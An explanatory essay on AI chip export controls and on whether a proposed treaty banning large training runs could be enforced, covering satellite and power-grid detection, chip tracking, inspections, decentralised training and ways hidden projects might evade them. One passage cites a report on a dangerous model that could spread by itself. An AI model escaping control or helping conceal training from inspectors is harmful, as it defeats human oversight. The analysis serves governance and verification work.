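Some evidence suggests that the controls have worked. Smugglers would not risk prison, and their customers would not pay them, if Chinese companies could easily get equally good chips at home. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that limits on chipmaking machines have made it more expensive for China to mass-produce chips. It adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western ones for at least the next few years. China also has much less computing power than the West. Broadcom's TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026 provided about as much as China had in total at the end of 2025.

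The strength of the Chinese models released since, above all Kimi K3, is evidence against the controls' effectiveness. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that smuggling and loopholes may have let "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology reach China. The controls have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, a more advanced type than the controls were supposed to permit.

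Both sides can be right, because a shortage of chips does not lead to an equal shortage of ability. At the historical threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about two years to match what the rival can do today, but estimates of the Chinese lag were only around six months. Chinese developers can read published research and may have distilled American models. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers rather than to develop new models. The Chinese totals leave out any computing power Chinese companies rented abroad.

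The strength of Chinese models suggests that denying China chips produced a smaller lead than supporters of the controls hoped. It is poor evidence that the controls denied China few chips. Without the controls, China might have produced better models or more of them, but researchers have no comparison country with which to measure this.

The lead is small partly because a single training run uses very little of a country's computing power. A run of 10^26 operations would keep about 8,000 H100s busy for a year at 40% of their top speed. China's stock of chips at the end of 2025 could in principle have done more than 200 such runs in a year, though many companies share those chips and need them to run existing models. A shortage on that scale limits how many experiments a laboratory can try and how many customers it can serve, but it does not stop a well-funded company from training one very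 large model.

To prevent even one such run, a government would have to know where the existing chips are and how they are being used, rather than rely on keeping chips scarce. It would also have to find the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers hid.

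## Engineering estimates of whether banned training could be hidden

No government has tried to stop large training runs everywhere, so nobody knows from experience how many would escape notice. Researchers have estimated the chips, power and people a secret project would need, and how much of that inspectors could detect. Much of this work starts from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### The proposed limits

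The treaty would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would first check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

Developers would be allowed to use at most 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Scher and colleagues say that 50 to 100 models had already taken more than 10^24 operations to train by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so a state can't stop people from running them, but it might stop anyone from improving them much.

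The treaty also limits hardware, because inspectors can't count operations on chips they don't know about. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

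*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international controls, only four of which set a hard limit on training. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limit, another proposal allows 10^25 operations, and the other two allow 10^27. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, which helps explain why the limits differ up to a thousandfold.

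### Finding large sites

The largest AI data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists xAI's Colossus in Memphis at 350 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 240. Their owners planned to expand them to 1.5 and 1.2 gigawatts, about as much as the world's largest aluminium smelters use.

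A site like that needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The owner could bury the lines, but the digging would show up in satellite images. Inspectors could also visit smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that nobody had filled them with chips. Sales records offer a separate check. Scher and colleagues think even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

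By one estimate, intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. It is uncertain whether they could find sites with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, says satellites can readily detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, which would power roughly 6,000 H100s along with cooling and other equipment.

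A company could hardly hide a data centre of the kind now used for frontier training. But states can't enforce a limit as low as 10^24 operations with satellites alone, because 1,000 H100s could reach it in about 12 days.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 2.1 years, and at the high end, in about seven months.

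*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, 66 times the treaty's limit. If training methods improve threefold a year, developers could match GPT-5 within the limit about 3.8 years after its release. If methods improve sixtyfold a year, developers would need only about one year, so they could already do it.

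The estimates probably differ so widely partly because researchers measure different things. Anson Ho and colleagues arrived at the threefold figure in 2024 by measuring how well language models predict text. Scores on difficult tests may show much faster progress, because they also rise when developers choose better data, add more post-training or let a model reason longer before it answers. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can also inflate an estimate if the researcher counts only the small model's training. The period matters too, since one big invention raises the yearly average far more over two years than over ten.

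*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a related weakness in laws that use training compute to identify the most capable models. These laws are based on the assumption that new abilities come mainly from bigger training runs. If developers can get those abilities by having a model reason for longer, a model below the threshold may be more capable than one above it.

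A government that kept lowering the threshold would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, which is partly why the treaty would restrict research. Rahman assumes that methods would still improve by 50% a year under such a treaty, so a tenfold fall would take 5.7 years. No country has tried a research ban that could test this assumption.

A research ban that slowed progress would also make long secret training runs more worthwhile. At today's pace, a run longer than about 4.5 months makes little sense, because someone who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall calculates that under the treaty the longest sensible run would be about two years. A secret project would therefore have more time to finish, but a longer run would also be exposed to inspectors for longer.

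### Training without a large site

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging them over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Decentralised training avoids most of that traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then send the others a compressed summary of the changes. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some computing.

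*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by large companies that link their own data centres from training by communities that work together over the internet. The companies' data centres would be easy to find, so community training matters more for a ban.

The largest community training run as of March 2026 produced Covenant-72B. Participants who could join or leave freely trained the model, which has 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for a similar-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023.

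GPT-5 took about 140 times as much computing. Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade because it doubts that such projects can gather enough chips, though it thinks internet connections could support much larger runs.

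A training run could break a ban with a fixed limit without catching up with the frontier, though. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 operations that the treaty would allow, and at 20-fold yearly growth the largest run would pass that limit about three months later. But Covenant-72B was a public project that anyone could join. Its organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s, so every participant would have had to register under the treaty.

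A secret project could not recruit strangers so openly, but Rahman finds that decentralised training could stay under the proposed thresholds at a higher cost. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not reveal such training, because it can look like ordinary computing, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

### Looking for small sites

Scher and colleagues thought electricity records would not help find sites much smaller than 10,000 chips. Parshall is more hopeful, because even 16 H100s constantly draw about as much power as 20 American households. Electricity companies have already found illegal users of that size. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

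Where electricity records can't identify a site, inspectors could visit likely buildings at random. If one building in 1,000 hid banned chips, about 3,000 visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such building. Smaller training runs would be harder to catch because they need fewer sites, and halving the number of hidden sites would double the number of visits needed.

Parshall estimates that American inspectors would need about 2,600 visits a year to have a 95% chance of catching some part of a 10^26 training run within two years, and about 24,000 a year for a 10^25 run. Under less favourable assumptions, the figures rise to about 6,700 and 40,000. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these rates are feasible. Parshall gives no figure for a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24, which would presumably be even harder to catch.

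These estimates also assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips, and they leave out sites that generate their own power. They depend on accurate electricity data, which a government hiding its own project could falsify. China apparently failed to find much of the Bitcoin mining hidden there, which is another reason to treat the estimates with caution, though some local officials may have made little effort to look.

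### Following the chips and the people

Because small sites are hard to find from outside, the researchers put more weight on tracking chips from the factory and on getting people to report violations. Under the draft treaty, each government would send the treaty's technical body an updated register every 90 days, listing the location and type of the chips in each large cluster, and would give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer. Governments could start registering new chips fairly soon because few factories make them, but they would have much more trouble registering chips already in use, especially smuggled ones. Companies would do much of the work, since they would have to declare their clusters to their own governments.

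Barnett suggests that new chips should work only while their location can be verified. Older chips lack this feature. Manufacturers could add tracking through software updates, but owners could refuse to install them. Scher and colleagues also doubt that current chips are secure enough to stop a determined state from tampering with the tracking.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Cloud companies' billing records are already useful for this, according to Ansari, who rates the readiness of 20 hardware measures. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when users weren't trying to disguise it. A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would be better, but chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop one, and it might take another four years to become widespread. Ansari finds that the measures a treaty would need most are generally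 the least ready.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more ambitious device, a second processor that sits in a sealed case, checks what the AI chip does and can block forbidden uses. Rival countries would worry about hidden flaws in each other's designs, much as people once suspected the NSA of weakening the Data Encryption Standard. One solution is for each side to build its own checking processor, with the chip locking if the two processors' results differ.

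Inspectors would have to watch the factories as well. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, foreign observers and detailed tests on perhaps one device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, those tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The system could probably exempt consumer chips, so most people would barely notice it. Companies, however, would own chips that might not run everything they wanted to run.

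Until such devices exist, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres, as American regulators already do at commercial nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident inspectors. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off.

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes immediately. The treaty would offer informants asylum and cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation. Scher and colleagues consider such programmes very useful for checking on other countries but less dependable for finding chips at home. They expect people to come forward because such a treaty would probably exist only if many people were already worried about AI. There is less reason to expect informants from a project that recruits only people who reject those worries, or in a country where informing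 is dangerous. Rahman also recommends forensic accounting, which could trace a project's spending without an informant.

The treaty's provisions for surprise inspections are weak. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but would face at most 20 inspections a year. Each inspection would also need the agreement of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

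Searching for small sites would intrude on more people than inspecting large data centres. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers with high consumption, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice. Parshall thinks the search could concentrate on businesses, which have weaker privacy protection under American law, because a home could hardly power or cool 16 H100 chips without attracting notice. This constraint would weaken as chips became more efficient.

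### What would end the option of restraint

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could reverse each one. He calls a model dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, help build a model that could, or become one after modification.

| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training methods keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute; someone trains a dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate without people |
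| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chips; decentralised training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads beyond the United States and China, or the two go to war |
| Reversible | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse foreign inspectors; states are unwilling to punish violations |

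All the developments in the first row involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses to a dangerous model that could spread by itself. These responses include setting off electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet, but he doubts that even these would be enough.

He also warns that governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it, so he wants them to start tracking chips now. This is good advice if tracking is cheap and the risk is as large as he believes. But the warning is hard to test, because its supporters can always say that time is short without saying when it will run out.

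### How far to trust the estimates

Scher, Barnett and Rahman all work at MIRI, which favours a halt to the development of superhuman AI. This gives them reason to present a ban as feasible but urgent, and they largely do. Rahman's finding is still fairly credible because it exposed a weakness in his colleagues' treaty. Parshall works elsewhere but used Rahman's simulator and MIRI's thresholds, so his results are not fully independent. Epoch AI's work on decentralised training is a better outside check. It supports the view that training a frontier model over the internet is technically possible, but that getting enough chips would be difficult.

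Scher and colleagues' most questionable assumption is that people can safely keep using existing models. They wrote in 2025 that these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. In 2026 Barnett warned that AI companies were racing to automate AI research. If a model can already do much of that research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use it as well as how they train new ones.

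The treaty also leaves large data centres intact so that people can keep using AI. A monitored site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours and reach 10^26 in less than 12 days. If its government expelled the inspectors, other countries would know at once but might have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because destroying the chips would mean losing the benefits of using them, and they trust that the threat of punishment would deter a government from trying this.

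Ansari considers Milton Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one. Mueller sees AI as a product of ordinary computers, networks and software, so he thinks a state could control AI only by controlling computing in general. His view is too pessimistic about controlling frontier training today, which takes data centres that use as much power as small cities. But it becomes more persuasive each time better methods reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and say it would be wrong to try.
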